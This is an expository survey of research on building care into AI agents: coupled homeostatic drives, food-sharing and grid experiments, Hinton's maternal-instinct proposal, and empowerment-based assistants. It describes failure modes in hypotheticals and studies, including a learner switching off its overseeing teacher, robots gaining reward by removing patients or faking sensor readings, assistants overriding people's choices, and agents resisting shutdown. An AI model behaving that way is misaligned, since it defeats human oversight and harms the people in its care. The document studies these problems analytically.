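A related suggestion is that developers train models on weighted sums of several rewards, which can favour maximising one goal at the expense of others, and that training with concave functions would teach models to balance their goals. The evidence cited is a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that weights helpfulness and harmlessness linearly. That paper doesn't describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini, which produced the worst runaways. In these tests, the penalty for excess was part of the reward for each need, so a model that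 maximised the plain sum of the rewards would also have stopped consuming. The hypothesis therefore depends on the further claim that models carry over a general habit of neglecting one goal from their training, which nobody has tested here.

The researchers also mention a gradual drift in the models' internal activations. They compare it to stress or boredom but warn against taking the comparison too literally. They did not measure activations, so they can't confirm the drift from the logs.

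Limited ability could also explain much of this. These were small models, and keeping track of two changing numbers over 100 steps is harder than keeping track of one. But the limit would have to be quite specific, because in the extreme run the model could read a level and correct it, but did so for only one of the two needs. In the logged steps, whenever the first need fell below its target, the model supplied it in the next step and consumed none of the second resource. Even at step 100, when the second need was almost 11,000 units too high and the first was 6 units short, the model gave the first exactly 6.

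The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* favours the self-imitation hypothesis. But self-imitation should affect a model with one need too, and the abstract leaves open why the runaways happen only with several objectives. One possible reason is that a model with more needs has to wait less often. Suppose each need is below its target half the time. A model with one need should then answer 0 in about half its steps, so its history contains plenty of waiting to imitate. With two needs, both are high enough in only a quarter of the steps, so the history consists mostly of consuming something. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models seemed unable to wait when they had two needs, although they managed it with one.

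Similar breakdowns occur in other long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which language models run a simulated vending machine. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. As in BioBlue, the failures did not depend on the model's context window filling up.

Some of these explanations make different predictions, and *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes experiments that could tell them apart. The simplest is to delete the history and show the model only the current levels. The model then can't imitate its past actions, so if it still raises a level that is already far too high, self-imitation is not the whole explanation. Another is to insert a runaway sequence into the history of a model that has been doing well and see whether it continues the sequence. Pihlakas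 also suggests describing inaction to the model in positive terms, to test whether it has trouble waiting. Running the original prompts on newer models would help too, since failures caused by limited ability should fade as models improve.

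## Care as sharing another's need

Most of the agents in these tests had only their own needs to regulate. A designer who wants an agent to care for someone else can add that being's need to the agent's drive:

D = D(self) + w × D(other)

The coupling weight w sets how much the other's drive counts. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 1 it weights both drives equally, and above 1 it gives the other's drive more weight than its own. The reward is still the fall in D from one step to the next, so an agent that maximises its return keeps D low over time.

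Suppose the ward robot's battery is 15 points below its set point, its patient's hydration is 20 points below, and w = 0.5. With plain distances, D = 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 25. A glass of water raises the patient's hydration by 5 points and gives the robot a reward of 2.5, while 5 points of charge give it a reward of 5, so it charges first. With w = 1.5, the reward for the water rises to 7.5, so the robot brings the water first.

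The robot observes the patient's thirst if the hydration reading is among its inputs, but it is moved by the thirst only if its reward depends on the patient's hydration. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) shows the difference in a toy world where people get thirsty and a learner can either bring them water or do a task of its own. If the learner's reward doesn't depend on what happens to the thirsty people, relabelling every harm as a benefit leaves its training unchanged. One such learner had the people's thirst among its inputs and still missed about 0.35 requests per step. The proof is one line long, and Balogh doesn't claim that care can never arise from richer training. For instance, thanks can give a selfish learner a reason to help, but only while its own task gives it less reward than the thanks do.

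### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the coupled drive on trained agents. They based the task on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, one agent (the possessor) has food, and the other (the partner) has none and cannot act. A fed agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry at each step, and then stays hungry until it gets food. The possessor can eat, which leaves it fed, or pass the food, which leaves the partner fed. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

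Each agent's drive is −ln p, where p is the desired probability of its state. Yoshida and Man set p to 0.95 for fed and 0.05 for hungry, so the drive is about 0.05 when an agent is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. They compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

| Condition | Possessor observes partner's state | Partner's drive counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
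| Affective empathy | No | Yes, with w = 0.5 |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, with w = 0.5 |

Only the coupled agents learned to share. Without coupling, the agent with the food rarely passed it, whether or not it could observe its partner's hunger, and runs stayed short. With coupling, both agents stayed alive for long runs.

The selfish possessor let its partner starve even though this ended the run for both agents. Under the difference reward, a fed possessor that keeps eating can't reduce its drive any further, so it loses nothing when the run ends. A selfish agent rewarded for each step it survived would have had a reason to feed its partner. The experiment therefore shows only that this particular selfish reward doesn't lead to sharing.

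### When sharing pays

With w = 0.5, a fed possessor should pass the food to a hungry partner, at least if only the next step counts. Hunger raises an agent's drive by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the possessor eats, the partner stays hungry, which adds 2.94w to the coupled drive. If it passes the food, it has a 10 percent risk of becoming hungry itself, which adds 0.294 on average. Passing therefore adds less to the coupled drive when w is greater than 0.1.

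If both are hungry, eating leaves 2.94w and passing leaves 2.94, so the possessor should feed its partner first only if w is greater than 1. The same method covers all four cases:

| Possessor | Partner | Passing is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | w > 0.1 |
| Fed | Fed | w > 1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | w > 1 |
| Hungry | Fed | w > 10 |

With w = 0.5, the possessor should share only when it is fed and its partner is hungry.

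The possessor has more reason to share when it counts later rewards, because a fed partner stays fed for ten steps on average. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the end of the run, sharing once is better than never sharing if w is greater than 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.011. But if both agents are hungry and the possessor is going to feed both, it only has to decide who eats first, and the threshold on w for feeding the partner first is still 1.

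### Sharing on a grid and in an open field

Yoshida and Man then made sharing take more work. On a strip of five positions, the partner was stuck at the left end and the food was at the right. Each agent's energy had a set point of 0, fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with a meal. The run ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. One delivery takes about ten steps, including the walk to the food and back, and replaces the energy the partner loses in 33 steps, so a possessor has plenty of time to feed both.

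The drive here was the square of the deviation, so the decision to share also depended on how hungry each agent was. Suppose the possessor is short by 0.2, the partner is short by 0.4, and food reduces either shortage by 0.1. Eating would reduce the possessor's drive by 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03. Passing the food would reduce the partner's drive by 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07. Half of that reduction counts, which is 0.035, so the possessor should pass. If the partner were short by only 0.3, the half that counts would be 0.025, and the possessor should eat.

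In the last world, both agents could move around an open field, collect food and feed each other. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move, and accidents occasionally dropped a healthy agent to that level. An agent that could not move died after about 300 steps unless its partner brought it food. In one recorded run, a coupled agent fetched a pellet for its stranded partner, which could then move again.

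The agents without coupling learned no such behaviour in either world. This is more surprising in the field, where any agent might need rescuing. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man (2024) concluded that prosocial behaviour requires some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis.

### Reading a partner's expressions

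In these experiments, the simulator gave the possessor its partner's exact internal state. A real carer has to work from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an expression, a list of five numbers that the same fixed neural network computed from each agent's energy. The possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a second network, a decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and computed the partner's drive from the estimated energy.

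The table shows how many steps the pair survived on the grid, averaged over 20 runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A possessor with coupling alone had no view of the partner, so it has only one result for each kind of decoder.

| Decoder | What the possessor observes | Observation alone | Coupling alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
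| Trained | Decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained | Raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained | Decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats dies after about 333 steps, so the possessors with observation alone did about as well as if they had ignored their partners. Coupling made the pair live roughly six times as long. Adding observation to coupling seems to help further, but the intervals overlap.

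Surprisingly, possessors that relied on untrained decoders, which were just random networks, kept their partners alive much longer than possessors without coupling did. This didn't happen in the simpler food experiment, and Yoshida and Man suspect that the difference is related to the continuous energy scale on the grid.

One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that networks of this type, if they have little or no constant offset, output zero when the input is zero and otherwise scale the output with the input. The set point on the grid was zero, so a random decoder would return some multiple of the partner's true deviation. The estimated drive would be the wrong size but still lowest at the set point. A decoder that returned 0.3 of the deviation would shrink the squared drive to 0.09 of its true value, and the effective coupling weight from 0.5 to 0.045. Because the multiple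 would differ from run to run, the partner's need would affect some possessors strongly and others hardly at all, which fits the wide intervals.

### Unseen needs and false readings

In the food experiment, possessors with coupling alone could not tell when their partners were hungry, so they passed food very often. One reason is that, by the one-step calculation with w = 0.5, a fed possessor should pass whenever it puts the chance that its partner is hungry above 11 percent. The chance rises above that level every third step, although a fed partner stays fed for ten steps on average. On the grid, these possessors fed their partners at many different energy levels, and the partners' drives varied widely.

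Oversupply did no harm in the food experiment, but it can harm a patient. Suppose patients arrive with a hydration of 50, 60 or 70 in equal numbers, and the robot cannot measure it. If the target is 70, the robot's best option is to give everyone two glasses, which leaves one patient 10 points short and another 10 points over. A hydration sensor solves this, but the robot could then manipulate the sensor's reading.

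A robot that reads pain from faces can reduce its drive by treating the cause, by giving a sedative that relaxes the face, or by asking the patient to smile. Balogh's answer is to judge care by changes in the recipient's actual state and never by reports. The learner in the toy world gives every action an acceptability from 0 to 1 and avoids actions below 0.5. A missed request should score 0.2 and poisoning 0. If a source that always reports that everything is fine supplies a fraction f of the training signal, the score for a missed request drifts to

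(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1

which reaches 0.5 when f = 0.375. For poisoning, it takes f = 0.5. Trained networks matched these thresholds to within 0.003. The source doesn't have to be malicious, only cheerful.

The learner's own reward can corrupt its readings too. Yoshida and Man's decoder learned only from the possessor's energy and expressions. If the possessor's reward had also trained the decoder, the easiest way to get more reward would have been to read every partner as well fed. Balogh's design likewise keeps the learner's reward from influencing its judgement of harm. But somebody still has to observe the patient's true state, and often the only signs of pain or loneliness are what the patient says and shows.

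### When the sufferer dies or leaves

A coupled drive can also fall because the other being is no longer there. Suppose the patient is 20 points below target, w = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Four glasses of water, one per step, earn the robot

2.5 + 2.25 + 2.03 + 1.82 = 8.6

If the software drops patients from the sum when they die or leave the ward, removing the patient earns the robot a reward of 0.5 × 20 = 10 at once. The robot gets more reward by getting rid of the patient than by giving perfect care. Looking away has the same effect if the software counts an unobserved patient as having no need. Yoshida and Man's agents could not exploit this, because a partner's death ended the run for both.

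The designer has to assign a suitable drive to a patient's departure or death, just as for a robot that can end its own run. If a departed patient keeps the last recorded drive, the robot gains by sending away a patient who is about to get worse. If death counts as a drive of 100, this patient's death lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the robot has a reason to prolong a dying patient's life against the patient's wishes.

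New arrivals also create a bad incentive. Admitting a patient with a drive of 20 lowers the robot's reward by 10, and even perfect care recovers less than that, so the robot gets more reward by refusing new patients. If the designer excludes the loss at admission from the reward, the robot gains from every needy arrival, and it can again gain by creating needs and then relieving them. It is probably safest for people to decide on admissions and discharges, though the robot may still influence their decisions.

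### Choosing the coupling weight

If w is too low, the carer puts its other interests first. Suppose the hospital also gives the robot a reward of 3 for each errand. At w = 0.5 a glass of water earns 2.5, so the robot always does the errands first. Balogh works out the same problem for a penalty on harm in the toy world, where a thank-you earns 3. With a penalty of 10, the learner prefers to neglect people once its own task earns more than 13, and with a penalty of 1,000, once it earns more than 1,003. As with penalties for side effects, a fixed penalty is reliable only if the learner's own reward is bounded. If that reward always lies between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough.

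If w is too high, the carer neglects itself. Above w = 10, a hungry possessor that plans one step ahead gives its food even to a partner that has just eaten. An agent that plans further ahead should avoid this, because it can't help anyone once it has starved, but that depends on how well it plans. The problem gets worse with more partners. Ten patients, each with w = 0.5, together outweigh the robot's battery by five to one. Dividing a single weight of 0.5 among them gives each patient 0.05, which is below the 0.1 at which a fed possessor that plans one step ahead starts to share.

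Balogh uses a veto instead of weights. The learner may choose only among actions that meet the standard of 0.5, or among the least harmful ones if none do, and it picks between those using its own reward. The standard must account for future harm. If the water is poisoned and the deadline is two steps away, continuing its own task harms nobody yet but leaves no time to swap the water and serve it. In tests, learners with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, but Balogh had given them an accurate model of a very small world and a ready-made set of 27 categories for judging actions. A veto also gives care absolute priority, so even a trivial need can block valuable work if the standard is too strict.

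### Exaggerated distress

A robot carer that reads need from expressions rewards people for looking needy. Suppose Anna is 10 points short of water and looks it, while Ben is 4 points short but looks 12 short. If drive is the squared distance from the ideal water level and a glass supplies 5 points, one glass would reduce Anna's drive by 100 − 25 = 75. The robot goes to Ben instead, because the glass appears to reduce his drive by 144 − 49 = 95, although the true reduction is 16 − 1 = 15.

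The partners in Yoshida and Man's study could not exaggerate their hunger, because a fixed network produced their expressions. A partner that could learn its expressions would have a reason to look hungrier than it was. If its own need were bounded, it would gain priority by exaggerating but have no use for unlimited supplies, so the damage would be limited. That limit would not apply to someone who wanted the supplies for another purpose.

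The robot can check a display against the effect of its help. If Ben has had three glasses of water and still looks 12 points short, he may be faking. But he may instead have an illness that stops him from absorbing water, and a robot that assumes he is faking will abandon the patient who most needs attention. An independent sensor is a better check where one exists, but it doesn't prevent extortion. Anyone who can hurt a patient can make demands on a robot that cares about that patient, and a higher w makes the robot willing to give up more.

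### Patients unlike the carer

The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. A patient whose face is stiffened by illness may show little pain while feeling a lot, and a robot that had learned from normal faces would judge the patient comfortable. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses a similar assumption, that other agents probably receive similar rewards in similar situations. This is a reasonable first guess in its simple grid worlds, where agents can harm one another or hoard resources, but it fails when needs differ. For example, a robot that runs best at 15°C would try to help patients by keeping the ward at 15°C, which is too cold for them.

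The set point can differ even when the need is the same. If a patient with kidney disease should stay at a hydration of 60, a robot that assumes 70 will keep bringing water until it estimates the patient's drive as zero, when the patient is actually 10 above the correct set point.

One repair is to learn what the other being values instead of assuming it. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes an agent that tries to maximise its own reward plus another agent's, without receiving the other's reward directly. It learned the other agent's values well enough that the other did almost as well as when its reward was shared directly. To do this, the first agent needed a special strategy for exploring which actions the other found desirable, which on a ward could mean trying things on patients to find out which ones hurt.

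Another repair is to consider many possible needs. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), the agent estimates the value of its actions under several randomly generated reward functions. Its total reward combines the task reward with a penalty for side effects and an incentive for empathy. This may protect needs that the designer didn't think of, but random reward functions are a crude substitute for knowing what the patient needs.

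A carer may also fail to extend its care to new people. Balogh found that a learner trained with two named people, Anna and Béla, failed a newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases. A learner that processed everyone the same way helped newcomers immediately, but that design works only if people in the same situation have the same needs.

### Proposals for a built-in caring drive

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doubts that people can keep much smarter systems submissive. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled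 by her baby". He added that most such AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die.

Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton admitted he didn't know how to build this. It also reports two replies from the same conference. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, called Hinton's idea the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who heads the alignment company Softmax, favored building collaborative relationships between people and AI over instilling human values in it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called the idea a simplified version of his own proposal, in which AI systems can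 act only to achieve given objectives and within hard-wired guardrails. His guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans, along with plain rules such as not running people over.

LeCun's version at least specifies what engineers would have to build, but listing "empathy" as a guardrail doesn't resolve any of the difficulties of a coupled drive. Hinton's claim that a caring system would keep its instinct is plausible for an agent that judges the future by its present drive, like the robot with a reason to block a new set point. But the claim doesn't explain how the system would acquire the instinct or whether the instinct would be aimed at the right thing.

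*Recreating the caring drive*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes training an agent to care for another. The agent would first earn reward for its own survival. Once a weaker "baby" agent appeared, the parent's whole reward would depend on how long the baby survived. Researchers would then study how the resulting agent's care worked and build a cleaner version directed at people. The post acknowledges several flaws in this plan. A very capable parent might keep the baby in something like cryosleep, where it would survive for a long time but do nothing. Animals also evolved to withdraw care when resources run short, and a parent may only be projecting its own needs onto a baby that happens to share them.

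A commenter objected that human instincts for infant care are probably a few simple reactions, such as disliking a baby's cry, and that culture supplies the rest. Harrison Dupré similarly asks in *Mommy Issues* whether a maternal instinct exists. The commenter would rather have programmers write the drive to care by hand and test it, because dangerously capable AI would already exist by the time anyone could simulate thousands of generations of intelligent agents.

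In November 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and he answered, "Not really." Balogh's toy world is a later attempt, with partly discouraging results. The learner has a teacher, the "mother", who stops it when it is about to do harm. If the learner can switch her off, and the reward it gets from thanks for helping is less than about 82 percent of its own task's reward per step, it switches her off while still obeying the rules of care. Hinton's argument relies on a learner choosing to keep its caring mechanism, but Balogh has no general result on whether it would.

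### Would vulnerable agents come to care by themselves?

Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that the coupling will develop without designers having to write it in. They argue that an agent with a fragile body, in a world where some damage is permanent, has to model the other agents that affect its survival. Protecting a useful partner's ability to act then protects the agent's own future options. Because the agent controls even itself imperfectly, it may come to distinguish less sharply between itself and a reliable partner, and treat the partner's welfare as part of its own.

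The food-sharing result they cite in support fits their argument poorly. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents were vulnerable too. In the open field, they could be stranded and depended on each other for rescue, yet they didn't help. Care appeared only when the researchers put the partner's drive into the reward. The test isn't decisive, since these agents weren't rewarded for survival itself and didn't seek to keep their options open. A fair test would give uncoupled agents both motives and a longer future to plan for.

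The argument also explains care for useful partners better than care for helpless ones. A bedridden patient is neither a reliable collaborator nor a source of future options for a robot. *Recreating the caring drive* uses parenthood rather than friendship as its model because people shouldn't expect to be useful to a superhuman AI. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. Neither claim has experimental support so far.

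### Care that leaves a person weaker

Li's concern for human agency also applies to the coupled drive. A good carer sometimes acts against what a person currently wants. Suppose getting out of bed after an operation raises a patient's drive by 4 today and lowers it by 1 on every later day. With γ = 0.9, the later reductions add up to 9, so the robot should encourage the patient to get up. With γ = 0.5, they add up to only 1, so it should let the patient stay in bed.

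A longer horizon helps only if the drive records what the patient stands to lose. If the robot can fetch everything the patient needs, the patient's drive stays at zero whether or not the patient can walk, so the robot earns no reward for helping the patient walk again. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, calls this kind of service catering. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's research on caregiving, Rousse describes a good caregiver as someone who supports the other person's developing ability to act independently. He warns that if systems satisfy every immediate request, people could gradually lose the capacity to care about things and take responsibility for them, a loss that a drive based only on unmet needs does not measure.

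## Care as widening another's choices

A rival definition of care measures what the other being can do instead of how well its needs are met. It is meant to detect losses of ability that a needs-based drive misses. A carer that follows this definition opens doors, clears paths and keeps out of the way. The main advantage is that the carer doesn't have to know what the other being wants, since wants are hard to infer and can easily be faked.

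### Counting options

The simplest measure of a person's choices is the number of states they can reach within a set number of steps. Suppose a person is in a corridor with three open rooms and a locked door that leads to five more. They can reach 3 rooms while the door is locked and 8 once someone opens it. Researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2, which gives 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) with the door locked and 3 bits (log₂ 8) with it open. A robot rewarded for the increase gets a reward of 1.42 for opening the door, whichever room the person wants to enter.

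A plain count ignores how reliably the person gets what they choose. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a finer measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which a person sends an action and a later state comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the person's actions can carry about the state T steps later:

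E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

S is the later state, A is the sequence of actions, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S) is large when many different states may follow. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the actions. The maximum runs over all the ways the person could mix their actions. If every action has a certain result, H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as in the corridor. A lift with buttons for two floors shows the difference when results are uncertain:

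| Lift | Reachable floors | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the chosen floor | 2 | 1 bit |
| Goes to the wrong floor one time in ten | 2 | 0.53 bits |
| Ignores the buttons and picks a floor at random | 2 | 0 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to motivate an agent's own behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) credits Salge and Polani with applying it to people. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high.

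### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's ordinary reward. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. Over 100 trials, it always freed the person to reach the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements was faster, at 2.57 steps, when it had only two candidate goals to consider and one was correct. When the true goal was not on its list, its success rate fell to 55 percent. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence.

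Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on a spacecraft-landing game. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the landing site. Players landed 33 percent of the time when the copilot's reward included an empowerment bonus, compared with 17 percent without it. They found parts of the task easier with the bonus, but their ratings of their own control did not differ significantly after correction for the number of questions.

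True empowerment takes too long to compute while people play, so the copilot in this game simulated ten random continuations and used the variance of the lander's final positions as the bonus. This substitute worked here, but variance measures how spread out the positions are, not how many there are, so the bonus could favour two distant options over eleven closer ones. For example, if a craft can reach only positions 0 and 10, the variance is 25, but if it can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10, the variance is 10.

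In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) looked for measures of another agent's choice that a helper could estimate just by watching. They used the number of states the other agent (the leader) can reach, the entropy of its later states, and the entropy of its next action. The helper's only substantial reward was one of these measures, summed over time with discounting.

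In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, this helper became about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers attribute this to captures being rare, while the choice measure gives feedback at every step. In a third test, a helper handed out goods to two consumers whose preferences it didn't know. The consumers failed to get what they preferred 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when goods were handed out at random.

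These results depend on a measure that can mislead. In foraging and tag, the helper's reward was the entropy of the leader's next action. The researchers calculated this from the leader's policy, so they did not test whether the helper could learn it by watching. The entropy is also high when the leader is undecided. A leader equally likely to go in any of four directions scores 2 bits, while one that is 97 percent likely to go the right way, with the rest split evenly, scores 0.24, so a helper that showed an undecided leader the right path would lower its own reward.

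### Measuring influence in larger worlds

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea practical for larger environments. Their helper learns to estimate the probability of a future state with and without knowing the person's current action. Its reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If pressing a button raises the chance of a later state from 25 to 100 percent, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The helper therefore looks for situations in which the person's actions strongly affect what happens later.

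They call the average of this quantity effective empowerment, because it uses the person's actual behaviour rather than the best possible mix of actions. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The guarantee holds on average across possible goals, not necessarily for a particular person's goal.

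In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook and this helper scored 91, compared with 69 for a cook with a random helper. A helper that inferred the cook's rewards scored only 39, but it may have been a weak example of the inference approach. In another kitchen, a different pot was nearly full, but the helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion there, adding to the effect of the cook's choice.

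No real people took part. Effective empowerment also gives no credit for a choice that a person always makes the same way, because an action that never varies carries no information. A patient who chooses tea every morning scores zero for that decision, even though they would get coffee if they asked.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related method to coding assistants. It uses a language model's uncertainty to find the points in a program where the next step is a real decision. The assistant learns to write the predictable code up to such a point and leave the decision to the programmer.

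### Counting goals

All these measures count options that the person doesn't want. Suppose the person can already reach three rooms, and the robot can open either a door to five storerooms or a door to the one room where the person's daughter is waiting. The robot opens the door to the storerooms, because that brings the total to 8 rooms instead of 4. The count also depends on how the designer divides up the world. If each floor tile counts as an option, an empty hall offers more options than a small library.

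Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals. For each goal g that a person might have, V(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power is

W = log₂ (V(g₁)² + V(g₂)² + …)

Squaring favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

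V(g) depends on a model of the person, including the person's mistakes, so more options are not always better. Suppose each option on a menu serves a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability 7.4 / (6.4 + k), where k is the number of options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.55 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.13 |
| 20 | 28% | 1.57 |

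The robot offers about six options. If it underestimates the person, it offers too few, and the person never gets the chance to prove it wrong by choosing well from a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham warn that training may produce a convenient but false model of people. They also found that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach more goals.

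In their small experiment, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the form of the measure from axioms but adds no experiment. It suggests fixing the problem of the storerooms by weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it. The robot then has to learn about the person's goals after all, as in an assistance game.

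### Horizons and commitments

A helper that looks only one step ahead may see no gain from unlocking a door several steps away, and may even do harm. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' worlds, the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. Helpers with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance because the leader had fewer options inside. Helpers with a long horizon stayed out of the way.

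The researchers also ran the method of Du and colleagues with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened a door for the leader only with horizons of 2 to 5, and left the dead end clear only with horizons of 1 or 2, so it passed both tests only with a horizon of 2.

Looking further ahead causes a different problem when people want to commit themselves. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to prevent people from having children for that reason. Suppose a woman has 16 options in her present flat and wants to move in with her daughter, where she will have 4. If the robot blocks the move, she keeps 4 bits a day. If it doesn't, she has 17 options today, which is 4.09 bits, and 2 bits on every later day. With γ = 0.9, the totals are

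4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 if it blocks the move
4.09 + 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22.1 if it allows the move

A robot that counts only today's choices would allow the move, but a robot that plans ahead would block it. Similarly, in the landing game, a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action and then obey, because a person whose orders it never carried out would have no real choice. In their worked example, where the human errs 10 percent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once. But the robot in the example gives no weight to later power, so the example doesn't show what a far-sighted robot would do.

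### Bystanders

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 random layouts per row.

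| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant occupied the bystander's goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it did not benefit the user. The problem is therefore not limited to empowerment, and goal inference was clearly worse in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues think that the assistant inferring goals froze the bystander to remove a disturbance. The empowerment assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it gained less from freezing it.

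Rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it. It made no significant difference to the bystander in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under the new reward.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those with the least. In their basic version, each person contributes −1 divided by their effective number of options. Reducing a person's options from two to one therefore changes their contribution from −0.5 to −1. No gain to one other person who starts with two options can offset this loss, since even a million options would add slightly less than 0.5. But gains to two such people can offset it. If each goes from two options to five, they add 0.3 each. The 2026 version has a parameter ξ that strengthens the protection.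 The loss then outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each, so protecting one person against gains to seven others requires ξ = 3.

### A patient who refuses water

The two definitions of care differ most clearly when someone refuses help. If a patient is 20 points below the hydration target and refuses a glass of water, a robot with a coupled drive still gains by getting the water into the patient. It will stop only if the drive also includes the patient's distress at being forced. A robot that protects choice gains nothing today from forcing the patient, so it leaves the glass within reach. Leaving the choice to the patient also protects a kidney patient whose target the robot has set too high.

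The difference shrinks as the second robot looks further ahead, because death removes every option. Suppose the patient has 8 options a day, forcing water removes all choice for one day, and respecting the refusal carries a probability p of death before tomorrow. Forcing the patient gives a higher total if

p > (1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.5 the robot never forces the patient. With γ = 0.9 it forces the patient when the risk exceeds 11 percent, and with γ = 0.99 when the risk exceeds about 1 percent. The calculation is the same whether the patient is delirious or has thought carefully about refusing treatment. Most people would treat these two cases differently, so a rule for respecting refusals needs a judgement of competence, which neither definition includes.

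### A child near a stair

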